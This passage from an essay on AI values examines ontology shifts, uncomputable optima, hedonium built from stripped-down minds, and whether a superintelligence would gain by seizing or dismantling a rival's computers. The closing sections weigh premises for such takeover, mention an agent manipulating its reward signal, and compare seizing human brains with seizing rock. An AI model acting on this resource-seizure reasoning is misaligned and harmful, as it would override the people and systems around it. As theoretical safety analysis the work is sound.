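His agent has a model with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state sets the probability of each sensation the agent might have. The agent has a value function U over the states of this model. It then comes to believe in a new model, which has different states but the same possible actions and sensations.

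De Blanc's idea is to describe every new state in terms of the old ones. A map φ gives each new state x a probability distribution over old states i. The value of the new state is the average of the old values, weighted by these probabilities:

U′(x) = Σᵢ φ(i | x) · U(i)

To find φ, de Blanc adds a second map, from the old model to the new one, and looks for the pair of maps that makes the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. Suppose the agent is in some state of the new model and moves left. It can predict the result directly, or it can translate the state into the old model, predict the result there and translate that back. The two predictions should agree for every action, and the same should hold when the agent starts from the old model. The models should also agree on what the agent will sense. He measures each disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard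 measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and picks the pair of maps with the smallest total.

In de Blanc's example, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program searched from random starting points and found several solutions that small changes couldn't improve. The second column below gives the best map from ten runs, and the third applies that map to the agent's goal. The last column applies it to a different goal, under which the four old squares were worth 1, 2, 3 and 4.

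| New square | Matching old square | Value if only the right end counts | Value if old squares were worth 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. Under the graded goal, the old values rose by 1 at every step, but the new ones rise by 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, even though the new squares are also evenly spaced. Someone who cared about distance along the corridor would presumably prefer equal steps of 0.75. The structure of the two models doesn't show which of these the old values "really" meant.

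De Blanc also observed that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This overstates the accuracy for the middle square, because the round trip returns the same square only about 28% of the time. The inaccuracy doesn't matter in his example, where only the right end has value.

He acknowledged that the method is ad hoc, applies only to this type of model and takes too much computation for large ones. He left open what to do about continuous models or an agent whose sensors change. A further limit, which matters more for values like pleasure, is that the method matches states by what the agent can do and sense. Suppose a new theory shows that the old state "smiling person" covers both happy people and people who only act happy. If both kinds respond identically to everything the agent does, the method gives the agent no reason to value them differently.

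De Blanc considered avoiding this by defining value over sensations, which keep their meaning when a theory changes. He found this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for changes in the world, and the agent may manipulate it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory of AIXI-like agents from rewards to any continuous utility function. That allows many more goals, but a builder would still need a rule for finding the diamonds inside a program.

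### Values that refer to things in a model

In his 2020 post *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argued that human values have the same difficulty built in. People care about trees, cars and other people, and did so long before anybody had heard of quantum fields, so their values can't take complete low-level states of the world as input. But people also care about how things actually are, not only about their own estimates. Someone can want a person who went missing ten years ago to be happy, and never find out whether they are. In statistical terms, the inputs to human values are latent variables, which a model infers and nobody observes directly.

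The latent variables a person values belong to that person's model of the world, which may be wrong. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. A system trying to satisfy this person could use the person's model and make bad predictions, or use a better model, which contains no ghosts. If the value function then scores every state the same, every attainable state is value-optimal, and the values provide no reason to seize anything. The person might decide that they had valued respect for the dead all along, but that looks more like choosing a new value than translating the old one.

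Observers can't infer the answer from an agent's behaviour alone. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, notes that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a world model, so nobody can recover both without further assumptions. Recovering a model of the environment is more feasible when the goals are known. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Everitt and Abel proved that if an agent can handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals, a model of its environment can be recovered from its policy (its rule for choosing actions). For goals with n steps in sequence, the error in each recovered probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A recovered model must still use some set of latent variables, and *Math for AI safety* leaves open whose they would be.

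Wentworth expected some concepts to survive a change of model. Even an alien could use the concept "tree", for example, because examining one tree gives information about others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turned this into a theorem in *Natural Latents*. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has a concept that fully explains how the parts are related. The first agent's concept is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever the second's is, if and only if either part alone is enough to determine the first agent's concept.

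The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets this condition. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk provide almost no further information about a distant one. The second agent's concepts must capture all the information that the chunks share, which includes the temperature, so the second agent must represent it in some form.

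Diamond probably does well by this standard too, since either half of a crystal reveals the lattice. It is much less clear that friendship or a good life does. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticises the work on natural latents for relying on gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely dealing with friendship, beauty or goodness. Condensation, a newer theory by Sam Eisenstat, aims at a similar guarantee. Its central claim, according to *Elementary condensation*, is roughly that any two agents who carve up the data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. Even if that is true of friendship, an agent can have the concept without caring about friendship.

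*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) exactly defines one simple kind of translation between ontologies. Each ontology is a list of features, each with a number, and a fixed linear rule turns one list into the other. If an AI counts carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14 separately, adding the three numbers gives a human's single count of carbon. The total alone is not enough to recover the separate counts. Someone who learned about isotopes might also no longer want to give them equal weight, and a correct translation of their old concept would then not reflect their new values.

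### Minds with only the pleasure left

Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA series*, described an AI with hedonism as its final goal that aims to fill the universe with hedonium. To save resources, it leaves out every mental faculty that isn't needed for pleasure. It might simulate only a mind's reward circuitry, without memory, perception, language or executive function (roughly, planning and self-control). It might also ignore neuron-level detail, replace common computations with tables of stored answers, or let many minds share most of their machinery.

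The AI in this example uses any shortcut that leaves the pleasure intact "according to its definition of pleasure". Two different kinds of system fit that description. One has the definition itself as its final value, for example a certain pattern of activity in reward circuits. For this system, any shortcut that preserves the pattern preserves the pleasure. The other values pleasure, whatever that turns out to be, and treats its definition as a hypothesis that might be wrong, so it alone has a reason to check the definition.

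It is hard to see how the AI could check whether a simplified mind still feels pleasure. With people, the evidence is mostly what they say, do and remember, and the brain activity that accompanies the pleasure. The AI could remove one faculty at a time from a simulated mind and see whether the mind still reports enjoying itself, but it can't report anything once language is removed. Restoring language afterwards wouldn't help if the mind had no memory during the experience. Checking is even harder if the AI replaces computations with tables of stored answers, because the tables give the same outputs and the reports would stay the same even if the pleasure had disappeared.

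The AI could still measure activity in the reward circuits. But scientists link that activity to pleasure by studying brains whose other faculties are largely intact, and the AI would need to know whether the link holds without those faculties. On one theory, pleasure consists partly in making a creature want and pursue things, so removing executive function may remove the pleasure too. On another, pleasure is a quality that certain activity has by itself, so the bare circuit may be enough. It isn't obvious that more data about circuits would show which theory is right, so the question is at least partly conceptual. Sharing machinery also makes experiences harder to count, since Bostrom's argument about split wires suggests that minds without independent circuits may amount to fewer experiences than the AI thinks.

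How to act under this uncertainty is a choice among values. Suppose the same matter supports 1,000 times as many stripped minds as whole ones, and each stripped mind has as much pleasure as a whole mind if it feels anything at all. Suppose also that the AI is certain that whole minds feel pleasure but sees only a 1% chance that stripped minds feel anything. The expected pleasure from stripped minds is still ten times higher. An AI that maximises expected pleasure would build only stripped minds and accept a 99% chance that the universe contains no pleasure at all, while a more cautious hedonist would keep at least some minds whole. If the same matter supported a million times as many stripped minds as whole ones, the first AI would build only stripped minds as long as the chance that they feel anything was better than one in a million.

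## Whether a procedure for finding the optimum exists

An AI that knew exactly which arrangements of matter count as pleasure would still have to find the best one. Forste said he had yet to come across a "decision procedure for optimality". He could have meant a way to derive the right values, to recognise whether a given state is optimal, or to find an optimal state.

Bostrom mostly answered the question about deriving values. He took values as given and did not assume that anyone could deduce them from self-evident axioms. That is a fair answer to that question, because a system can act on values it can't justify. But when Forste wrote back about "calculations of optimality", he seems to have meant finding the optimum, which Bostrom had said almost nothing about.

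Recognising and finding are separate tasks, and one can be easy when the other is impossible.

### Values that no program can apply

Suppose every state in S includes a memory chip with a program on it. Suppose also that V is 1 if the program would halt when run with unlimited memory, and 0 if it would run forever. These values are strange, but they satisfy premise 1, which only requires fixed values that rank physical states.

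Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose there were such an algorithm. Someone could then write a program D that runs the algorithm on D itself, loops forever if the output is "halts", and halts if the output is "runs forever". The algorithm would be wrong about D either way, so it can't exist.

An algorithm that ranked states by V could decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do. For a program p, it would compare a state whose chip contains p with a state whose chip contains a program that stops at once. The first state is at least as good as the second exactly when p halts. So no algorithm can rank every pair of states by these values or recognise every optimal state.

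Finding an optimal state is trivial, though, because the system can just load the chip with a program that halts immediately. A system can therefore reach the optimum without having a decision procedure for optimality in the strict sense.

Greater intelligence wouldn't remove the limit on recognition. A superintelligence that runs on a computer is an algorithm, so Turing's proof applies to it. It could settle far more cases than people can, but never all of them. The only exception would be a system that used a physical process no Turing machine can imitate, and nobody has found such a process.

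Henry Rice extended the result in the early 1950s by proving that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem covers "ever prints a proof of Goldbach's conjecture" and "gives the same answers as this other program". It doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as its length, or of its first million steps, since anyone can check those directly.

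Pleasure may depend on what happens inside a program and not only on its outputs, in which case Rice's theorem doesn't directly apply. Even then, no algorithm can always tell whether a program ever contains any happiness. A programmer can put an arbitrary program p before a simulation of a happy mind, so that the simulation starts only when p has finished. An algorithm that could always tell whether the combined program contains happiness could also tell whether p halts, which no algorithm can do for every p. A hedonist AI can easily avoid this problem by building minds that don't wait for another program to finish. It would face the problem only when judging programs that somebody else had written.

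### The busy beaver

Finding the optimum is impossible in general only if the value function rewards something that no algorithm can maximise. The best-known example uses Turing machines. A Turing machine has a head that moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s, and a small table of rules for what to write, which way to move and which internal state to enter next. Only finitely many machines have n states, so among those that halt when started on a blank tape, at least one runs for the most steps. That number of steps is BB(n), the nth busy beaver number, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

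Let V be the number of steps that the machine described on the chip would run before halting, or 0 if it would never halt, and let the chip have room for a machine with n states. A best state exists for every n, and its value is the busy beaver number BB(n). But no algorithm can compute BB(n) for every n, because it would solve the halting problem, since any n-state machine that runs for more than BB(n) steps never halts. No algorithm can produce the machine that runs longest before halting for every n either, because running that machine and counting its steps would give BB(n).

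The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that the fifth is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the winning machine in 1989, but nobody proved that it was optimal until 2024. One expert, Allen Brady, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it.

The hard part was ruling out all the other machines. There are about 16.7 trillion with five states, but a more efficient way of listing them reduced the number to 181,385,789. The collaborators then wrote "deciders", programs that each determine whether the machines in some large family halt. No decider worked on the last thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these enters its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, far too many for anyone to have found the loop by simply running the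 machine. The proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, verified the whole argument. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet later used the AI system Claude to translate nearly all of the proof for a second proof assistant, Lean, and the last missing piece followed on 25 July 2026.

The sixth value is still open. The record-holder dates from June 2025, and its running time is at least a tower of powers, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, in which the number of 2s is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) described the numbers involved as physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

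According to BusyBeaverWiki, 1,458,704 six-state machines remained undecided in May 2023 and 608 on 30 October 2026, though the latest list counts machines known to be equivalent as one. The number may well keep falling, but some of the remaining machines look hard to decide individually.

The best-known is Antihydra, identified as a hard case in June 2024. It behaves like a pair of counters, a and b, that start at 0 and 4. If b is even, a goes up by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2. If b is odd, a goes down by 1 and b becomes (3b + 3)/2, except that the machine halts if a is already 0. The pair runs (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36), (7, 56) and so on. If b is even about half the time, as with a fair coin toss, a grows by 0.5 per step on average and moves away from 0. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* therefore classes Antihydra as "probviously" non-halting, a blend of "probably" and "obviously",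 but nobody has proved that it never halts. The rules resemble those of the Collatz problem, which halves even numbers and replaces each odd number x with 3x + 1, and which mathematicians have been unable to solve for decades.

AI systems already help with this work. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini models that studied about a thousand undecided six-state machines. For eleven machines with no published analysis, the system found arithmetic rules of the Antihydra kind and proved them in Lean. These rules describe exactly what each machine does and make it possible to skip enormous numbers of steps at a time. Each machine halts if and only if its rules lead to a certain configuration, but whether they ever do is unresolved for all eleven.

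Uncomputability does not show that a single case is unsolvable. For any particular n, some very short program prints the right value of BB(n), even if nobody knows which program it is. Only the infinite list of values is uncomputable. A superintelligence with particular values and a particular amount of matter faces a single case, and might solve it.

Even a single case can be impossible to prove. Blanchard and colleagues describe a machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, and halts only if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that it can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove the value of BB(748). Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, conjectures that ZF can't prove even the value of BB(20). A system that reasoned only from those axioms could have the optimal 748-state machine and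 be unable to prove it optimal.

### When the number of states is finite

All of these examples depend on what a program would do with unlimited memory, which no physical computer has. A closed computer with N bits of memory has 2^N possible configurations. After that many steps it has either halted or returned to an earlier configuration, in which case it will loop forever. So if V depends on what a real machine does with the memory it has, an algorithm can evaluate V.

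More generally, if S is finite and an algorithm can compute V(s) for each state, comparing the states one by one (exhaustive search) always finds an optimal state. The system can then recognise any other optimal state by checking that it has the same value.

Checking every configuration would take too long. A system that has to set just 400 bits (50 bytes) has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible configurations, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Lloyd estimated in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002) that everything in the universe so far could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations. If examining a configuration takes at least one operation, a computer made from all the matter in the observable universe and running since the Big Bang wouldn't have finished.

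Lloyd's estimate starts from a theorem in quantum mechanics that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Matter of density ρ within the distance light has travelled in time t has an energy of roughly ρc² × (ct)³. Multiplying this by t and dividing by ħ gives ρc⁵t⁴/ħ operations. With a density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10¹⁰ years, this is about 10¹²⁰ operations. Lloyd also estimated that this matter could store about 10⁹⁰ bits.

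A system with a long future could perform more operations than the past allowed, but even squaring the number of operations to 10²⁴⁰ only raises the limit from about 400 bits to about 800. A quantum computer gets a similar improvement from Grover's algorithm, the fastest possible quantum method for searching an unstructured list. For the one-milligram diamond discussed earlier, specifying just the isotope of each atom takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ bits.

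But nobody would search through the isotopes to make a good diamond, because the structure of the value function makes nearly all of that search unnecessary. How much of the search a system can skip depends on how the parts of the best state affect one another's value.

Suppose there are 1,000 cells of matter, and each can take any of 1,024 forms. If each cell contributes to the total value independently, the system can choose the best form for each cell separately. If the cells are in a row and value also depends on how well neighbours match, the system can work along the row, storing the best arrangement so far for each possible form of the latest cell. The same method works for a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 cells, but the system has to store the best arrangement for every possible form of a whole layer of 100 cells.

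| How value depends on the cells | Rough number of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Each cell counts separately | 10⁶ |
| Neighbours in a row affect each other | 10⁹ |
| Neighbours in a cube affect each other | 10³⁰⁷ |
| No structure to exploit | 10³⁰¹⁰ |

The cube figure applies to one simple method, and a cleverer one might do better. Physicists and computer scientists have studied whether it could do much better, though under another name.

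### Optimal states as ground states

If V is minus the energy of a piece of matter, the value-optimal state is its lowest-energy state, which physicists call the ground state. Any result on how hard it is to find ground states therefore also applies to finding the optimum for at least this kind of value.

The standard example of a system whose optimum is hard to find is a spin glass, a magnetic material in which each atom's spin points up or down. Some neighbouring pairs have lower energy when their spins agree, and others when their spins differ. Often no arrangement suits every pair. If three spins are all neighbours and every pair should differ, two of them must still agree, so at most two of the three pairs can be satisfied. Six of the eight possible arrangements achieve this. In a large block, changing a spin to improve one pair spoils others, and correcting those affects more pairs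 in turn.

Francisco Barahona proved in 1982 that finding the ground state of a three-dimensional spin glass is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as filling in a giant sudoku. Here "fast" means the time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

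Comparing two arrangements of a spin glass is easy, because it only requires adding up the energies of the pairs. Recognising the best arrangement is much harder. Producing a better arrangement proves that a given one is not the best, but in general there is no known short proof that an arrangement is the best. A superintelligence could therefore keep finding better arrangements, and quickly verify that each was an improvement, without knowing whether it had found the best one.

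Physical processes don't provide a general shortcut either. When a real spin glass cools, it usually gets stuck in an arrangement that no small change would improve, with energy well above that of the ground state. A system therefore couldn't rely on finding the optimum by building the material and letting it cool.

How hard it is to find the optimum depends on the shape of the problem. Barahona found that flat, two-dimensional spin glasses are easy if there is no external magnetic field. In one dimension, even quantum materials are fairly manageable. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) note in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* that if there is a fixed gap between the lowest energy and the next, algorithms can compute the properties of the ground state in time that grows only as a power of the chain's length.

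### The spectral gap

The spectral gap is the difference between a material's lowest energy and the next lowest. It determines much of how the material behaves at low temperatures. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no algorithm can tell, for every possible set of interactions between neighbouring particles, whether the gap stays above zero as the material grows without limit.

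"Undecidability of the Spectral Gap" encodes Turing's halting problem in a material. For each input n to a universal Turing machine (one that can run any program), it describes a square grid of quantum particles with the same interactions everywhere. The ground state contains a record of the machine's entire run on n. A single record would not be enough, because the energy difference between halting and not halting shrinks to zero as the grid grows. The design therefore includes a pattern of tiles that never exactly repeats and contains squares of ever larger sizes, with a copy of the run along one edge of each square. Every copy long enough for the machine to halt adds a little energy, and the number of such copies grows with the area of the grid. The lowest energy per particle is therefore above zero if the machine halts on n, and approaches zero from below if it doesn't. An additional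 layer turns this difference into the presence or absence of a spectral gap.

For an agent whose value is minus energy, the result about energy per particle matters more. It means no algorithm can determine, for every such material, whether the best attainable value per particle in the infinite limit is zero or negative.

The problem is still decidable for a finite grid. The grid's energies are the eigenvalues of a finite matrix, and an algorithm can compute them to any desired accuracy, although the time needed may be absurdly long. But some of the materials in the proof look gapless at every size up to a threshold and then acquire a gap, and no algorithm can compute the threshold from the interactions. A system that tested small samples of such a material and then converted a galaxy into it could get something quite different from what it had tested.

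Probably no material that someone would want to build behaves like this. Cubitt and colleagues called their models "highly artificial" and didn't know whether small changes would destroy the effect. In 2020, Lucia, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Johannes Bausch extended the undecidability to one dimension, using markers that divide a chain of particles into segments. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia have since found that adding an arbitrarily weak penalty for each marker makes the gap problem decidable for that whole family of models. An algorithm then only has to check chains up to a certain length, which depends on the strength of the penalty but not on the program encoded in the chain. Their proof covers only this construction, so undecidability may survive small changes in others.

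Even when a question about an infinite material is undecidable, it can be possible to learn something about the answer. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) gives a procedure for producing upper bounds on the gap in the interior of a material that converge on the true value. But no general algorithm can produce lower bounds that converge, or calculate how fast the upper bounds are converging, so in general nobody can tell when an estimate is close enough.

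### An agent that doesn't know its world

So far the system has known the laws and interactions it is working with. A real system would also have to learn about its surroundings while acting on them. One can study this with AIXI, the idealised agent from the diamond-maker example, by asking how much of its definition an actual computer could carry out.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use a weaker standard than ordinary computability. A quantity is limit computable if some algorithm produces a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when they have settled. AIXI doesn't meet this standard, though Leike and Hutter think an ideal of a perfect agent should at least do that, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide for practical research.

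One reason is that AIXI picks the action with the highest expected reward, and two actions may tie exactly. Either would be fine, but confirming the tie can require comparing infinitely many digits, because two values that agree to a million digits may still differ at the next one. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. Another problem is that the original definition of value for an infinite future assumes that the agent's interaction with the world never ends. Leike and Hutter replaced it with a definition that builds up value step by step, which makes an ε-optimal version of AIXI limit computable, though still not computable.

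Most of what remains uncomputable comes from not knowing the environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an ε-optimal policy is computable if the agent knows the environment, the environment is computable and never cuts off, and the agent discounts future rewards computably. Rewards far enough in the future add at most a tiny amount, so the agent can ignore them and search a finite tree of possibilities.

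That tree can still be far too big. Suppose each step counts 10% less than the one before, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent wants to get within 0.01 of the best average. If it allows half of that margin for the future it ignores, it must look 51 steps ahead. With only two possible actions and two possible observations per step, there are 4⁵¹ branches, or about 5 × 10³⁰. A system that cared equally about every century would have no such cut-off. Leike and Hutter also point to earlier proofs that planning can be undecidable for an agent that can't fully observe its surroundings, even if it has a complete model of them.

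### Computable choice

Economists met the same difficulty in their theory of the rational consumer, who chooses the best option from any menu. Alain Lewis argued in 1985 that no Turing machine can compute even ordinary rational choice functions when menus can be infinite sets described by programs.

For example, suppose a menu always offers an apple, and also offers a cake labelled t if a certain program halts after exactly t steps. The chooser prefers any cake to the apple. It is easy to check whether a particular cake is on the menu by running the program for t steps, but choosing correctly from every menu of this kind requires knowing whether each program ever halts. The preferences are simple, and all of the difficulty comes from the menu. For a superintelligence, the menu is S, the set of states it can bring about, and working out what is physically attainable could be harder than working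 out what it wants.

In 1999, Marcel Richter and Kam-Chau Wong developed a computable version of the theory and showed that preferences an algorithm can apply have a value function an algorithm can compute. That removes one worry about premise 1, but a computable value function doesn't guarantee a computable optimum. Mathematicians have constructed functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that an algorithm can evaluate to any accuracy, but that reach their maximum only at points whose digits no algorithm can generate. This can happen only when several points tie for best, as with AIXI. If there is exactly one best point, an algorithm can close in on it by repeatedly excluding regions that are clearly worse. Even when there are ties, the system can always compute a point whose value is within a billionth of the maximum, so it loses almost nothing by settling for that point.

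### What worst cases leave open

Every impossibility proof here is about methods that must work for a whole class of problems, including the hardest ones, but a system with one set of values needs a method only for those values.

The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt used a worst-case argument against Bostrom's later work on superintelligence. He imagined a library of every possible program up to some enormous length. He accepted that it probably contains a superintelligent program, but argued that exhaustive search would never find it and that for many problems nobody knows a better method. Haggstrom (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, replied that if the library had no structure, people couldn't write useful programs either. Evolution produced the human brain without solving NP-hard problems quickly, and a designer can also make clever jumps that evolution can't. They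 were arguing about how people might find a superintelligence, but the reply applies at least as well to a superintelligence looking for good arrangements of matter. The size of S is therefore a weak argument that the search will fail, although the reply doesn't prove that it will succeed.

Finding a good approximation is also often much easier than finding the exact optimum. A system could cut a spin glass into cubes, find the best arrangement for each cube and ignore the links between them. In cubes 10 spins wide, only about one link in ten crosses a boundary, so ignoring those links causes only a limited loss, even in the worst case. The time needed grows only in proportion to the number of cubes, although a single cube of that size could already be very hard to solve. The same approach suits any values for which most of a region's worth depends on what is inside it. These include the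 additive values that make taking more matter most attractive.

For some problems, even getting close to the optimum is hard. Suppose a system has to satisfy as many conditions as possible, each of the form "at least one of these three switches is in the right position", with three different switches in each. Setting every switch at random satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven eighths is NP-hard, even when some setting satisfies every condition. The system can therefore get 87.5% of the value with very little computation, but guaranteeing more may take an astronomical amount.

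A diamond-maker is at the easy end of this range, because its optimum is close to one large crystal. For pleasure or a good life, nobody knows how the value of an arrangement depends on its parts, so nobody can say whether the best arrangement would be as easy to find as a crystal or as hard as the ground state of a spin glass. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that a few uses of matter are far better than nearly all the rest, an approximation that would be good enough for diamond might achieve very little of the value of the best arrangement.

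## Taking matter without knowing the optimum

A system that can't find the best arrangement of matter may still have good reason to seize a computer. It only has to judge that the matter will do more for its values afterwards than it does now. Premise 4 requires the expected value of V to be higher if the system takes the matter than if it leaves it alone, which doesn't involve a comparison with the best possible arrangement. In his message of 28 August, Bostrom wrote only that the other computer's arrangement was "sub-optimal", and a single better arrangement is enough to show that.

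The judgement is easiest for values that benefit from more computation. Suppose a system's goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible, and a rival uses a thousand chips to forecast the weather. The chips find no primes now, so running even a badly written search program on them would be an improvement by the system's values. The system could start without changing the hardware or knowing anything about the best possible chip.

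The system may also be unable to make the comparison. Suppose it values a chip by how long its program runs before halting, as in the busy beaver example. It has a program that it knows will halt after a trillion steps, and the rival's chip contains Antihydra, a program that probably never halts. Overwriting Antihydra gains a trillion steps if Antihydra never halts, but loses far more if it halts very late. No algorithm can get every comparison of this kind right.

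Estimating probabilities doesn't help much here. If each round of Antihydra's counters is like a fair coin toss, the chance of halting in a given late round falls by an average of 5 or 6% per round, while the running time grows by at least half. The expected running time is therefore infinite, and a system that maximised it would leave the rival's chip alone despite being almost certain that the machine never halts.

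Few agents would have such values. A more realistic difficulty is that the hedonist AI can't tell whether its stripped-down minds feel anything. It has good evidence that a working human brain sometimes feels pleasure, but much weaker evidence that the minds it would build from the same atoms would feel any.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Bostrom replied to Forste that values are more likely to be realised if a superintelligence holds them. He didn't claim that a superintelligence would know the optimum.

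In chess, a spectator can be nearly certain that a strong program will beat a club player without being able to predict its moves. A spectator who could predict every move could play as well as the program. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 99% for an 800-point lead. Nobody has worked out perfect play for chess, so the program wins without knowing the optimum.

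But the spectator's confidence depends on features of chess that may be missing in the case of a superintelligence. Chess ratings are based on many past games, whereas no superintelligence has a record of rearranging planets. The rules of chess also define a win exactly, and anyone can check for checkmate by looking at the board. There is a similar test for whether something is diamond, but not for whether something is friendship. If the system works from a slightly wrong definition of friendship, its skill will make the outcome worse, as it would for a strong chess program set to play for the wrong result.

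Chess is also a game of pure conflict, in which anything that helps one side hurts the other. But a rival's computer might be doing something the superintelligence happens to value, even if its owner has never thought about those values.

Bostrom's answer also doesn't show that the superintelligence should dismantle any particular thing. It only supports giving the system control of the matter. Similarly, someone with excellent taste in art may be the right person to run a museum, but she will probably leave most of the paintings as they are. If control has no drawbacks, a system that has it can't expect to do worse by its own values, since it can leave everything unchanged. To dismantle a computer, it must also judge that this computer is worth less than what would replace it.

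But control can destroy value. Finney claimed that slavery enforced by nanotechnology could be perfectly effective. Forste answered that nobody yet knew whether this was true, or whether anyone could build intelligences from scratch. He thought all future minds might be heavily modified descendants of uploaded people or animals. If so, a conqueror might be unable to replace the minds it destroyed.

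This matters because Bostrom's cost-benefit analysis of 31 August assumes that a conqueror can produce as much with the captured resources as the rival would have. Sullivan attacked a similar assumption about a nanotechnology laboratory that wipes out everyone else. He wrote that the laboratory might be able to copy an aeroplane, but asked whether it could modify one and what its staff would do when they got cancer. His argument is strong against human researchers but weaker against a system far better than any human at engineering, though even that system might at first lack facts that only its victims know.

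### How much better the matter could be

For values that benefit from computation, physics can be used to estimate roughly how much improvement is possible. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that came into wide use in 2025, draws about 1,000 watts and can perform about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second, which is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation.

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so an operation on the chip uses roughly 150 million times that minimum.

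The real gap is smaller, because a sixteen-bit multiplication in ordinary logic erases many bits. If it erases about a thousand, the possible improvement is a factor of about 150,000. But the limit falls with temperature, so a computer at 3 kelvin could in principle erase bits for a hundredth of the energy needed at room temperature. Charles Bennett also showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid most erasures by making its steps reversible, and Landauer's limit doesn't apply to steps that erase nothing.

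Lloyd's bound is much higher. One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the theorem behind his estimate for the universe allows about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second with that energy.

An engineer couldn't aim for this figure. Lloyd counted all of the kilogram's mass as energy available for computing, but in ordinary matter nearly all of that energy is locked up in atomic nuclei. Releasing it would amount to an explosion of about 20 megatons. Lloyd imagined the result confined to one litre, far hotter than the centre of the Sun, and nobody knows how to contain it, program it or correct its errors. A computer that used 1,000 watts and reached Landauer's limit at room temperature could erase about 3.5 × 10²³ bits per second, which is 27 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's number.

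The more modest factor of 150,000 is enough for premise 4. A system that achieved only 1% of that factor would still get 1,500 times as much computing from the same energy. It could be quite sure that a rival's chips were poorly designed even if it was very unsure what the best design was.

This is a reason to convert the rival's hardware eventually, but not to start there. The same engineering would improve the system's own chips and turn rock, which now computes nothing useful, into computers. All living human brains together weigh about 10¹⁰ kilograms, or roughly two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Earth's mass, so a system that wanted matter only for computing would gain almost nothing by starting with them. The factor is also of little use for judging values that more computing doesn't serve. For example, someone who values friendship can't infer from a chip's energy use that its atoms would do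 more for friendship in another arrangement.

### Making things worse by accident

Forste's fear of accidentally making things worse is, as it stands, a weak reason to spare existing computers, because leaving them alone might also be the worse choice. If the system has no idea which choice is better, its ignorance gives it no reason to prefer either.

His worry is stronger when the system has searched through many possible designs. Suppose it considers 100 designs that are all exactly as good as the present use. It knows the value of the present use, but its estimate for each design has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The design with the highest estimate will seem better than the present use by about 2.5 on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this "the optimizer's curse" in 2006. The correction is to lower each estimate in proportion to how unreliable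 it is. A superintelligence would presumably know this, but to correct by the right amount, it must know how large its errors tend to be, which is hard to estimate for designs unlike anything that exists.

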